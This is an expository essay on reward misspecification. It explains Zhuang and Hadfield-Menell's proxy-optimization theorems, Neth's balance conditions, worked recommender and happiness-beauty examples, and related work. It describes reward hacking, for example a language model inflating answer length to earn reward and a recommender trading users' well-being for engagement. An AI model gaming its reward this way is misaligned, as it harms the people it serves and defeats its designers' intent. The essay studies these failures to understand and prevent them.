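# Reward misspecification: how a designer can choose a proxy that makes a robot raise human utility

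## The designer's task and how it is modelled

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the objective someone writes for an AI system and the result that person wants. Almost every autonomous system combines a reward function, which scores each outcome, with an optimization algorithm, which searches for behaviour that scores highly. If the reward function omits something that matters, a stronger algorithm gets better at producing high-scoring outcomes, including some the designer would never have accepted.

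*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically with two parties, a "human" and a "robot". The human is any designer, from a single engineer to a company, and the robot is any AI system that acts to maximize the objective it receives. The designer has a true utility function, which says how good each state of the world is, but cannot write it out in full. So the designer gives the robot a simpler function to maximize, called the proxy. The designer's task is to choose a proxy that leads the robot to increase human utility.

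In the model, the robot is a black box. The designer knows only that it will raise the proxy. Any guarantee about a proxy must therefore hold for every route the robot might take, which in practice means checking the worst one. The designer succeeds if the world ends up better than it was before the robot began, even if it is not the best possible world.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers write objectives because telling a machine directly what to do is too hard. Nobody can write by hand a program that reliably steers a mobile robot through a cluttered room, because the vast majority of possible programs do nothing of interest when they run on realistic sensory input. Stating a goal and leaving an algorithm to search for behaviour at least guarantees behaviour that achieves something. Hadfield-Menell compares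 this arrangement to a compiler, which translates a programmer's readable code into instructions a machine can execute, with the goal as the source code and the trained system as the compiled program.

A robot that optimizes a proxy can fail through what Hadfield-Menell calls overoptimization, where the outcome does well on the specified objective and badly on the true one. For example, a recommender system may fill a feed with addictive or polarizing posts because those posts raise its engagement score. The optimization has worked, and more of it would make matters worse. By contrast, better optimization would help prevent the crash of a driver-assistance system whose computer vision missed an obstacle.

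### Why the full objective stays unwritten

Economists met the same difficulty in contracts. In a principal–agent problem, one party (the principal) wants something done and steers another (the agent) to do it with a contract that ties payment to results. Real contracts are incomplete, meaning they do not specify what should happen in every circumstance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite three causes from the economic literature: mistakes, trouble with enforcement, and the cost of thinking through and drafting further clauses. Similarly, AI designers overlook things and care about things that are hard to measure, and every addition to the objective takes engineering time.

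Oversight is the easiest of these to picture. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold without considering that this would include his food. In Hadfield-Menell's household example, a designer thinks of fetching coffee as a single task and overlooks a second one, not making a mess.

Incentives can also distort effort when some parts of a job are easier to measure than others. Hadfield-Menell draws on the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who studied agents with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which no standardized test captures well. A fixed salary may then serve the school better than a bonus. In another of his examples, a garage pays mechanics for each completed repair, which gives them a reason to invent faults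 because the owner can count repairs but cannot easily check a diagnosis. If every part of the job were equally hard to measure, incentives would be weak overall, but they would not pull effort from one part to another. AI tasks also tend to combine parts that are easy to measure with parts that are not. It is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding, difficult to reward defensive driving, and very difficult to reward good judgement about when to give way to another driver and when to go first.

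Specifying a reward in full is hardest for systems with open-ended output. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the contract comparison to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its predictions become the reward. The paper treats an action together with its reward as a contract. A complete contract would need the right reward for every pair of prompt and answer, and nobody can list all those pairs. More drafting time would not be enough either, because the meaning of a clause such as "no harmful bias" changes with the context. As a result, a model trained to be helpful may learn to write long answers, because length earns a higher score even when it does not help the reader.

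The designer seems to be in a worse position than an employer writing a contract. Stańczak and colleagues point out that social, economic and legal institutions let people get along with incomplete contracts. For example, nobody has to tell a new office assistant in writing not to knock over a colleague. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such background, and its only link to the designer's utility is the proxy. Unlike an employee, it also has no wishes of its own, so any conflict between designer and robot comes from what the designer wrote. This picture is probably too pessimistic for language models, since, as Stańczak and colleagues note, they absorb many signals about norms and values from their training data. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not cover how far a developer can rely on those signals to fill the gaps in a reward.

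### How a proxy can be wrong

A proxy can differ from true utility in several ways, which call for different remedies. The philosopher Sven Neth classifies them in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper on the same model, and treats the "subset proxy" as the central case. True utility depends on various aspects of the world, called attributes, and a subset proxy depends on only some of them. For example, a person who cares about health and counts steps uses a subset proxy, because health also depends on many things a step counter doesn't measure.

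A proxy can also include everything that matters but weight it wrongly. Suppose true utility is αx + βy, where α and β measure how much x and y matter. A designer who does not know α and β might use x + y, and the robot will then trade x for y at the wrong rate.

The proxy may also track something that the designer does not value but that tends to move together with what the designer does value. It then matters where the two move together. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that makes this precise. Given a reference policy, meaning a known way of behaving, a proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r with the true reward, with r above zero, across the situations and actions that the policy produces. The definition places no condition on other cases, so the proxy and the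 true reward may diverge there by any amount, and a robot that optimizes hard is likely to end up in those cases. If it earns proxy reward there while its true reward falls below that of the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provides a different and widely used way to classify faulty proxies. The researchers built nine such proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, playing an Atari game and dosing insulin. They sort the proxies under three labels, which they explain using traffic examples.

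- *Misweighting* means that proxy and true reward contain the same considerations but differ on their relative importance. If the city wants short commutes and little acceleration (to save emissions), a proxy that gives acceleration too small a penalty is misweighted.
- An *ontological* error means that proxy and true reward use different quantities to capture one concept. Congestion could mean long average commutes or low average speed, and the two can come apart.
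- A *scope* error means that the proxy measures the right thing over too small a domain. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

Misweighting is the same fault as Neth's wrong weights. Ontological errors mostly correspond to proxies that are merely correlated with the goal, as average speed is with short commutes in ordinary traffic. A scope error is best read as an omission: if traffic on highways and traffic on local streets are two attributes, the city's proxy mentions one of them. But the two schemes do not line up neatly. Among the ontological errors Pan and colleagues include a pandemic proxy that counts health and the economy and ignores political cost, and this is an omission by any ordinary reading. The label records how a designer went astray. For the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell the useful question is a different one, namely whether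 every attribute that true utility depends on appears in the proxy. (None of the labels marks a harmless group: when Pan and colleagues trained agents on the nine proxies, true reward dropped in five cases, at least one under each label.)

The model covers proxies that omit attributes, including those that also give the wrong weights to the attributes they mention, since the designer may combine these in any increasing way. It does not cover a proxy that mentions every attribute but weighs them badly or, as it stands, one that is only correlated with the goal. Neth points out that part of the mathematics extends to correlated proxies, because one of the results requires the proxy, but not true utility, to increase in the attributes the proxy mentions. Omitted attributes are still a sensible place to begin, since many of the reasons for using a proxy involve things that nobody can measure.

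### The parts of the model

The world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute. True utility U assigns a value to every such list. It is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. This is partly a matter of labelling, since a designer who dislikes pollution can enter clean air as the attribute. U only has to exist; the designer never has to write it down. But the model assumes that somebody has already settled how much of one attribute is worth how much of another, even when the attributes are the well-being of different people. Neth flags this as a hard problem in its own right and sets it aside.

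Resources limit what the robot can bring about. A constraint function C measures how much a state uses, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so every improvement uses resources. Once the state reaches the boundary, where C(s) = 0, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. This scarcity creates the danger in the model, because lowering an attribute the proxy omits always frees resources for one it includes, and the proxy measures only the gain. Without scarcity, the robot could improve the included attributes and leave the omitted ones unchanged.

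Each attribute also has a lowest possible value, its lower bound bᵢ. These bounds limit how much harm the robot can do, because it can take resources from an attribute only until that attribute reaches its lower bound.

The designer then picks J of the L attributes, where J is always smaller than L, and gives the robot a proxy function Ũ that depends only on the values of those J attributes. The remaining attributes are called unmentioned. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cap J to represent all the practical limits on what the designer can think of, measure and build in.

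Last comes the robot's behaviour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it as a path through the feasible states, which they call the optimization sequence. At each time t the robot changes the attributes at some rate f(t), so that the state is

s(t) = s(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du.

They call this incremental optimization. The world changes continuously from a given initial state s(0), and every state along the way must be feasible. They also assume complete optimization, meaning that in the long run the proxy gets arbitrarily close to the highest value that any feasible state allows or, if there is no highest value, grows without limit. The formal conditions otherwise leave the robot free to take any path, so the proxy need not rise at every moment or at any particular speed.

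The model makes the designer's task easier by leaving out uncertainty and strategic interaction between robot and designer, but harder by assuming complete optimization. Real systems need not approach that limit, because developers stop training, budgets run out and products change. This leads to Neth's main reservation, that results about where a path ends don't show how soon the robot gets there. He quotes Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. A designer can learn from the model that a given proxy will eventually do harm, but predicting whether that happens next week or in a century would require knowing much more about how the robot moves, which the black-box assumption rules out.

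### Sensitivity

To judge whether an exchange between two attributes is worth making, the designer needs a common measure for them. Suppose the current state uses the whole budget, and the robot moves a little of the resource to attribute i. One small unit of resource buys 1/(∂C/∂sᵢ) units of the attribute, because ∂C/∂sᵢ is what one more unit of it costs. Each unit of the attribute adds ∂U/∂sᵢ to true utility. Multiplying the two gives what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the sensitivity of attribute i:

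sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

An attribute's sensitivity is how much true utility changes per unit of resource spent on it in the current state. If the robot moves a small unit of resource from attribute k to attribute i, true utility changes by roughly the sensitivity of i minus the sensitivity of k, so the exchange helps the designer when i has the higher sensitivity. At the best feasible state no such exchange helps, so all the sensitivities are equal there, except perhaps those of attributes already at their lower bounds.

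Sensitivity can fall as an attribute grows. Each further unit may add less utility than the one before (decreasing marginal utility), which shrinks the numerator, or it may take more resources (increasing opportunity cost), which enlarges the denominator. Either alone can turn a good exchange into a bad one if the robot keeps repeating it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe sensitivity as how much the human cares about an attribute in the current state, so sensitivity changes as the robot changes that state. Even when a unit of each of two attributes adds the same to utility, one may have several times the sensitivity of the other because it is currently scarce and easy to increase.

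### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system, software that ranks videos, articles or posts for its users. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). From here on the letter C stands for diversity. True utility is the plain sum,

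U = A + B + C + D,

so a unit of each counts the same. What limits the system is room on the screen and the attention of its users. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this limit as

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Because each attribute is squared, each additional unit of it uses more of the budget than the last. Raising advertising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units in the budget, and raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

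Some of the four attributes are easier to measure than others. The designers in the example can measure advertising revenue directly from clicks and watch-time. Engagement quality and diversity take effort and money to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers settle for a proxy made of advertising revenue and engagement quality (A and B). The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, which leaves diversity and well-being high.

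Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe that start in words, so the numbers in this example are not from their paper. A, B, C and D start at (1, 1, 7, 7), and each has a lower bound of 0. The proxy is A + B, and the robot shifts resources evenly from C and D to A and B, always using the whole budget.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy A + B | True utility U | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D |
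|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 | 0.07 | not defined |

Each additional unit of an attribute adds 1 to utility and uses resources equal to twice its current value, so the attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice that value. At the start, a unit of resource raises utility seven times as much in revenue or engagement quality as in diversity or well-being. The robot shifts resources toward revenue and engagement quality, and true utility rises from 16 to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), where the sensitivities are equal and utility is the highest the budget allows. The proxy can still rise from 10 to 14.14, so the robot continues. By (7, 7, 1, 1), true utility has fallen back to 16. The trade is worst in the final stretch, where the proxy gains only 0.14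 and diversity and well-being together lose their last 2 units.

A designer who watches only A and B sees improvement throughout. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have helped. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted every pair and found that each eventually led to a loss. In the version with added numbers, the problem is symmetric, so every pair, simply added up, finishes at 14.14.

The model also allows paths other than the one in the table. A robot could first drop diversity and well-being to zero, which lowers true utility to 2 without changing the proxy, and only then increase revenue and engagement quality. It would finish in the same state, but true utility would be much lower along the way. Whether a proxy succeeds also depends on the initial state, since the task is to improve on it, so a proxy that fails in a well-run system may succeed in a badly run one. From (1, 1,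 1, 1), where true utility is 4 and most of the budget is unused, the same proxy still ends at 14.14 and leaves the designer far better off.

The example limits how much the designer can lose, whereas the model's theorems on loss concern proxies that can leave the designer arbitrarily badly off. A sum of squares increases in an attribute only while that attribute is not negative, so lowering diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. A robot that maximizes A + B therefore stops lowering diversity at zero, however low the lower bound is.

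In a two-attribute example from Neth, the constraint increases everywhere, so the lower bound determines how far the robot reduces the attribute it ignores. The attributes are happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Neither attribute can fall below zero. A robot that maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, which is a loss for a designer who began at (3, 3) and a small gain for one who began at (2, 2). If the lower bound on beauty is moved from 0 to −10, a change to Neth's numbers, the robot gives up ten more units of beauty for another 0.07 of happiness, and true utility falls to about −5.7.

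## When optimizing an incomplete proxy ends in loss

In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the robot gave up beauty until beauty reached the lowest value it could take. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is the general pattern. Their Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that is continuous, omits at least one attribute and is strictly increasing in each attribute it includes. If the optimization sequence converges, meaning that the world settles towards a single state s*, then every unmentioned attribute k is at its lower bound in that state:

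s*ₖ = bₖ.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the world settles at a state s* in which some unmentioned attribute k is still above its lower bound. The robot could then lower k by a small amount ε. Since the constraint function C is strictly increasing, this frees part of the budget, and since C is continuous, the robot can spend the freed part on a small increase δ in some mentioned attribute j. Write eₖ for one unit of attribute k and eⱼ for one unit of j. The new state

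s′ = s* − εeₖ + δeⱼ

is feasible. The proxy does not depend on k and increases in j, so it is higher at s′ than at s*. But under complete optimization a continuous proxy must have its highest feasible value wherever the path settles, so no feasible state can have a higher proxy value than s*. So k must have been at its lower bound after all.

This argument does not depend on the rate of exchange between k and j, because the robot would give up a great deal of k for a tiny amount of j. It does not depend on true utility either, so the theorem also covers proxies correlated with true utility. If a designer values only x but uses y as the proxy, and both draw on the same resources, a robot that maximizes y will drive x to its lowest value. Neth offers this as one explanation of why correlations disappear under optimization.

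Theorem 1 applies only if the robot's path converges, and it may not. Suppose x + y + z can be at most 10, no attribute can fall below zero, and the proxy is x + y. Every state with x + y = 10 and z = 0 gives the same proxy value, so the robot may drift among those states forever, though z still ends at zero. If the proxy can grow without limit, the path may never settle at all.

AI researchers had made the same point informally. Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that a system optimizing a function of only some variables will often set the others to extreme values. Rohin Shah, in his weekly digest of alignment research, the Alignment Newsletter, welcomed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper as a formal version of this warning. But extreme values are not always bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome in Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal". If a firm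 stops heating an empty warehouse, one attribute falls to its minimum, but the firm loses very little. Showing that the designer ends up worse off requires a further assumption about how much the unmentioned attributes matter.

### How large the loss can become

Theorem 2 supplies such an assumption. Pick any level of utility u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization "u-costly" if every path that maximizes the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or below. (If the proxy approaches its highest value and stays close to it, true utility stays down too. If the proxy only comes close from time to time, true utility may recover in between.) The theorem then reads:

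Two conditions are equivalent. The first is that the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every u. The second is that for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes, and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a number B such that optimizing the proxy is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

The set in the first half contains the states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u to the designer. A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and bounded, meaning that it fits inside some ball. A disk with its rim is compact, but a disk without its rim and half of an infinite plane are not. In this model the set is always closed, because U and C are continuous and both inequalities allow equality, so it is compact whenever it is bounded. It is bounded if moving the world far enough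 in any direction either violates the resource constraint or makes the state worth less than u. The test uses only the resource constraint, not the lower bounds.

The number B comes last in the order of quantifiers, so it may depend on the utility level, the proxy and the attribute. A designer who asks whether utility could fall to −100 gets one value of B, and a designer who asks about −1,000 may get a much lower one. In any single world the lower bounds are fixed and U is increasing, so utility can never fall below its value when every attribute is at its lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit" is therefore too strong for any one world. They prove that no level of utility is safe if the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute could be anything.

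To prove that compactness leads to loss, call a state "good" if it is feasible and worth at least u. If there are no good states, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, by compactness, attribute k has a lowest value among the states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u, which can serve as B. The proxy also has a highest value among the good states. If bₖ is below B, then even in the good state with the highest proxy value, the robot can lower k and make the same exchange as in the proof of Theorem 1, which produces a feasible state with a higher proxy value than any good state has. A robot that optimizes completely must therefore eventually exceed the highest proxy value among good states, and whenever it does, true utility is below u.

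In the happiness-and-beauty example, the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and the proxy is happiness. A designer who starts at (3, 3) has utility 6. Among the states within the limit that have utility of at least 6, (4, 2) has the least beauty, so B is 2. Beauty can fall to 0, so the theorem guarantees a loss. For a designer who starts at (2, 2) with utility 4, B is about −0.26. Beauty cannot fall that low, so the theorem does not guarantee a loss.

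Conversely, if compactness fails, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy. For some u, there is a sequence of feasible states worth at least u along which some attribute k rises or falls without limit. If k rises, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take k alone as the proxy and send the robot through the sequence. Between consecutive states, the robot passes through a state that is no higher than either in any attribute, which is feasible because it uses no more resources. The proxy grows without limit, and utility keeps returning to at least u. If k falls, they build a proxy from all the other attributes and extend it to all states with the Tietze extension theorem. The theorem guarantees a continuous function but not an increasing one, so this half of the proof needs another step.

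Neth gives a simple case in which compactness fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A robot that maximizes y lowers x to its lower bound and raises y as far as the constraint allows, which also maximizes the designer's utility. If neither attribute can fall below 0, the robot ends at (0, 5) with utility 10. If x can fall to −10, it ends at (−10, 15) with utility 20, so reducing the lower bound helps the designer here. But a different proxy can do harm under the same constraint and true utility. If the robot maximizes x and y can fall to −10, it ends at (15, −10) with utility −5.

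### Falling sensitivity

A designer can hardly check by inspection whether a set in hundreds of dimensions is bounded. Proposition 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions that guarantee it, in terms of sensitivity, the change in true utility per unit of resource spent on an attribute. The conditions are that

- the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero;
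- U and C are additively separable, which means that each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece;
- one more unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed positive amount η.

For example, suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 10 and true utility is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ. A unit of either attribute counts equally toward the limit, and each additional unit halves that attribute's remaining shortfall in utility.

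The proof traces a straight line of states out from the initial state. If no attribute falls along the line, resource use grows until the budget runs out, so any line that stays within budget must lower some attributes to free resources for others. Far enough along such a line, the rising attributes have lower sensitivity than the falling ones, so moving each unit of resource loses more utility than it gains. Because each unit of an attribute requires at least η units of resource, the amount moved keeps growing with distance, and utility falls without limit.

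These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The happiness-and-beauty example fails the last one, because adding a unit of beauty takes almost no resources when beauty is far below zero. But the example's good states still form a compact set.

Separability is the most restrictive of the three conditions. It excludes cases where one attribute makes another more valuable or easier to provide. For example, variety on a news site may be worth little unless the articles are accurate. When attributes interact like this, a designer can still use Theorem 2, but has to establish compactness some other way.

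### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not imply that the designer loses anything. In the happiness-and-beauty example, the set is compact, yet a designer who starts at (2, 2) ends slightly better off because beauty cannot fall below zero. Neth says the theorem shows only that optimizing the proxy would be bad if lower bounds were low, and they might not be.

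*Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to the version Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell submitted for review, names compactness as the key criterion in Theorem 2. The later version adds a second key criterion, that the lower bound of at least one unmentioned attribute must be sufficiently low. Neth argues that a designer who wants to predict loss in an actual world has to know where the lower bounds are, and that compactness does not determine them. His argument does not correct an error in the theorem.

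Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a floor. Suppose no state can be worse than some value m. Then every state is worth at least m, and the set of affordable states worth at least m is simply the set of all affordable states. That set is unbounded, since lowering attributes never breaks the budget. Neth makes the problem concrete by replacing x + y with the sigmoid function

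σ(x + y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x+y)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. It ranks all states exactly as x + y does, and the robot ends in the same place and does the same kind of harm, but compactness now fails. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause problems for decisions under uncertainty, so a condition that requires them is unattractive anyway.

This second objection applies more to the theorem as stated than to its proof. Theorem 2 covers every level u, and if utility has a floor, no robot can push it below every level. But the argument from compactness to loss uses only one level at a time. A designer who wants to know whether utility will fall below its current level only needs the good states to be bounded at that level. For the sigmoid, the good states are bounded at every level strictly between 0 and 1. So the argument still implies a loss relative to the start whenever the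 lower bound is low enough, but it doesn't imply an unlimited loss.

Later work confirms that a lower bound on utility does not prevent such losses. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study value functions that are bounded above and below. They call an AI system's value function catastrophic if, whatever the optimization method, optimizing it ever harder lowers expected human value to that of the worst state. In one of their models, which has finitely many possible states and none that humans regard as perfect, a catastrophic function exists if the system's values may differ from human values in even one state.

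Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, diverting one is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and diverting both causes a crash, worth 0. A system that assigns the same values as humans to the first three outcomes but assigns 1 to the crash will cause the crash if it optimizes hard enough. This result is weaker than Theorem 2, because it shows that a catastrophic function can pass the designers' test, not that every imperfect function is catastrophic. The fault is also different, because the system misjudges one outcome rather than omitting an attribute.

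### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes replacing compactness with two conditions that account for the lower bounds. Both rely on Theorem 1, which describes where the robot ends up. One condition, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound in every feasible state that maximizes true utility. By Theorem 1, the robot settles only where all unmentioned attributes are at their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it never settles in a state that maximizes true utility.

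Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. Each attribute is like a person negotiating for a share of fixed resources, and true utility describes the best settlement. The attributes missing from the proxy are like people with no representative at the table. Under Minimal Balance, the best settlement gives at least one of them more than the minimum possible. This is plausible if designers omit attributes because they are hard to measure, since being hard to measure doesn't suggest that an attribute is unimportant. It is less plausible if designers deliberately omit the attributes that matter least.

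A robot can miss the best state and still improve on the initial one, as it does from (2, 2). Neth therefore adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some unmentioned attribute k starts above its lower bound and matters so much that every feasible state with k at its lower bound is worse than the initial state. Since the robot settles in a state where k is at its lower bound, the designer must end up worse off than at the start. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, because the best state is at least as good as the initial one and so cannot have k at its lower bound.

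One of Neth's examples is a university department that uses the number of publications as a proxy for research success. The department could probably do better by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. Under Actual Balance, this is possible, but no number of minimally significant papers could be better than the department's present record. Neth connects this to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence until one knows why it was put there. The world may be far from optimal, but if its present arrangement gives some weight to everything that matters, removing whatever nobody measures is likely to make it worse.

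Neth's conclusion follows from Actual Balance, but the condition is already close to the conclusion. Once we know that every state with minimal significance is worse than the present, little more is needed to show that a robot heading for such a state will do harm. The condition also requires the designer to compare the present with states nobody has seen. Still, that is easier than determining whether a set is compact. People can often say with confidence that no gain elsewhere would make up for losing something completely, even when they cannot quantify that loss.

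The condition can also fail when the designer does lose. In the recommender example, the system starts with utility 16, and optimizing the proxy of revenue and engagement quality lowers this to 14.14. If only diversity or only community well-being fell to zero, the other three attributes could still bring utility to 17.32, so neither attribute is important enough on its own to satisfy Actual Balance. A weaker condition fixes this by requiring only that every feasible state with all the unmentioned attributes at their lower bounds be worse than the start. The recommender example meets this condition because the best such state has utility 14.14. Theorem 1 supports the weaker version equally well, because it applies to all the unmentioned attributes together.

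Neth also compares how much each condition assumes about utility. Many philosophers doubt that value comes in exact quantities, so a condition is easier to accept if it still holds when the numbers change. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, so it holds under any change that preserves those. Actual Balance requires an ordering of states from worse to better, though the ordering may have gaps. Compactness holds under any change of unit or zero point, which decision theorists normally allow, but fails under a change like the sigmoid that introduces a lower bound. This comparison overstates the difference between the last two conditions, because beyond the ordering, compactness requires only that utility have no lower bound. Cubing all utilities, for example, changes the distances between states but does not affect compactness.

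### Measuring the loss

A designer who knows that the proxy will do harm may still have reason to use it, if the alternative is expensive. Neth therefore defines two measures of loss. Let s* be the state that maximizes the proxy, and assume for simplicity that there is only one. Then

ideal proxy loss = max U(s) − U(s*),

actual proxy loss = U(s(0)) − U(s*),

where the maximum runs over all feasible states. Ideal proxy loss compares the outcome with the best the designer could have had. Actual proxy loss compares it with doing nothing, and a negative value means that the designer gained. The ideal loss is never smaller than the actual loss. Minimal Balance guarantees that the ideal loss is positive, and Actual Balance guarantees the same for the actual loss.

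Here are the results for Neth's two starting points, with happiness as the proxy and a lower bound of zero for both attributes. The best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with utility 6.64.

| | Start (3, 3) | Start (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Utility at the end | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Compactness | holds | holds |
| Theorem 2 guarantees a loss if beauty can fall below | 2 | −0.26 |
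| Minimal Balance | holds | holds |
| Actual Balance | holds | fails |
| Ideal proxy loss | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Actual proxy loss | 1.75 | −0.25 |

Without further information, only Actual Balance and the actual proxy loss correctly distinguish the two designers. Compactness and Minimal Balance cannot, because neither depends on where the world starts. Theorem 2 can do so if the designer also compares the actual lower bound with B.

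Neth shows that the ideal proxy loss is also the most utility a designer should give up to find out the true utility function and have the robot maximize it. In the example, the designer at (2, 2) gains 0.25 from the proxy but should still be willing to give up as much as 2.40 to have the robot maximize the true utility function instead. This calculation requires much more than an ordering of states, because the designer has to compare differences in utility with the amount given up. If several states maximize the proxy, there is no single loss, and Neth suggests using the state with the lowest true utility as a worst case.

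### The reviewers' doubts about monotonicity

All of these results assume that functions increase strictly in each attribute. Two of the four people who reviewed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected to this. One said that several assumptions lacked justification, including the assumption that U is continuous and strictly increasing. The other wrote that the monotonicity assumptions were "doing a lot of work" and that a hasty reader might think more was going on than there was. This reviewer restated Theorem 1 in ordinary language as the claim that if moving in one direction always makes more utility available in other directions, an optimal agent will move as far as it can in that direction. The reviewer's restatement of Theorem 2 was nearly a tautology.

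Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell replied that monotone, continuous utility functions are fairly standard in economics, where theories of consumers and producers are based on optimizing them. They conceded that such functions do not describe every situation naturally, such as when attributes take only discrete values or people are not fully rational. But they defended the functions as expressive and mathematically clean.

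This reply defends the assumption about U, but the argument for loss relies much more on the assumption about C. The proof of Theorem 1 never mentions U, and the step from compactness to loss in Theorem 2 does not require U to be increasing. Both require that lowering an unmentioned attribute always frees resources, which may not be true in practice. A site that loses its readers' trust may also lose advertising revenue, so a robot that maximizes revenue has a reason to preserve some trust. Suppose revenue x can be at most 4y − y², where y is trust. A robot that maximizes x then sets y to 2, where revenue peaks at 4, rather than to its minimum of zero. Whether the theorems apply to a given system therefore depends on whether the omitted attributes compete with the measured ones for resources or help to produce them.

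The reviewer who paraphrased the theorems also wondered whether the general results were just distorted versions of a simpler case, with linear utility and a convex constraint (one under which each further unit takes at least as many resources as the last). The reviewer was right about Proposition 1. If each attribute is measured by the utility it contributes, total utility is a sum of the attributes, and falling sensitivity to an attribute means that each further unit takes more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered to present their results in that simpler setting, and the reviewer raised the paper's score. The recommender example has this form, but the theorems in the later version remain general.

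More fundamentally, another reviewer doubted that a list of numbers reduced to a single value could capture human preferences over broad tasks, because people often have several objectives or cannot rank every pair of outcomes. Neth's balance conditions partly address this, since they require less than a numerical utility function. The conference's meta-reviewer for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell noted the philosophical concern and doubts about applicability to current systems, but judged that the technical contribution outweighed both and praised the paper for "formalizing accepted lore". That description is fair, because the theorems make a familiar worry precise enough to test and show that it is justified under some conditions and mistaken under others.

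### How soon the loss comes

None of the conditions determines when the loss will occur. The proof of Theorem 2 contains a threshold, but it is a level of the proxy, not a time. For the designer who starts at (3, 3), every feasible state with happiness above 4 has utility below 6, so a loss is certain once happiness passes 4. Happiness starts at 3 and cannot go above 4.25, so the robot can achieve about 80 per cent of the possible improvement in the proxy before a loss becomes certain.

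A robot that wastes nothing would follow a fairly benign path up to that point. It would first spend the unused part of the budget and reach about (3.58, 3), where true utility is 6.58, close to the best possible. It would then trade beauty for happiness. True utility is back to 6 at (4, 2), and the designer loses two units of beauty over the last quarter-unit of happiness. A robot that destroyed all the beauty first would lower true utility to 3 before the proxy changed. Actual Balance holds for both paths.

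Two recent papers relate the outcome to the robot's strength instead of to time. Cross and colleagues represent optimizing power by a number. At zero the world stays as it was, and as the number grows, outcomes concentrate on the states that the system values most. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the harm to an agent's capabilities and to how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it causes a catastrophe. But for any number of bits, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent improves on the status quo. On this view, the same proxy may work well for years with one generation of systems and fail with the next.

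Uncertainty and outside events complicate the timing further. Neth shows that the results also hold for uncertain outcomes if each attribute stands for an expected value, but true utility then cannot depend on how the attributes vary together. Other people and natural events change the world while the robot works. They may keep the robot from ever driving an attribute to its lower bound, or they may push the world sooner into states where the proxy is misleading.

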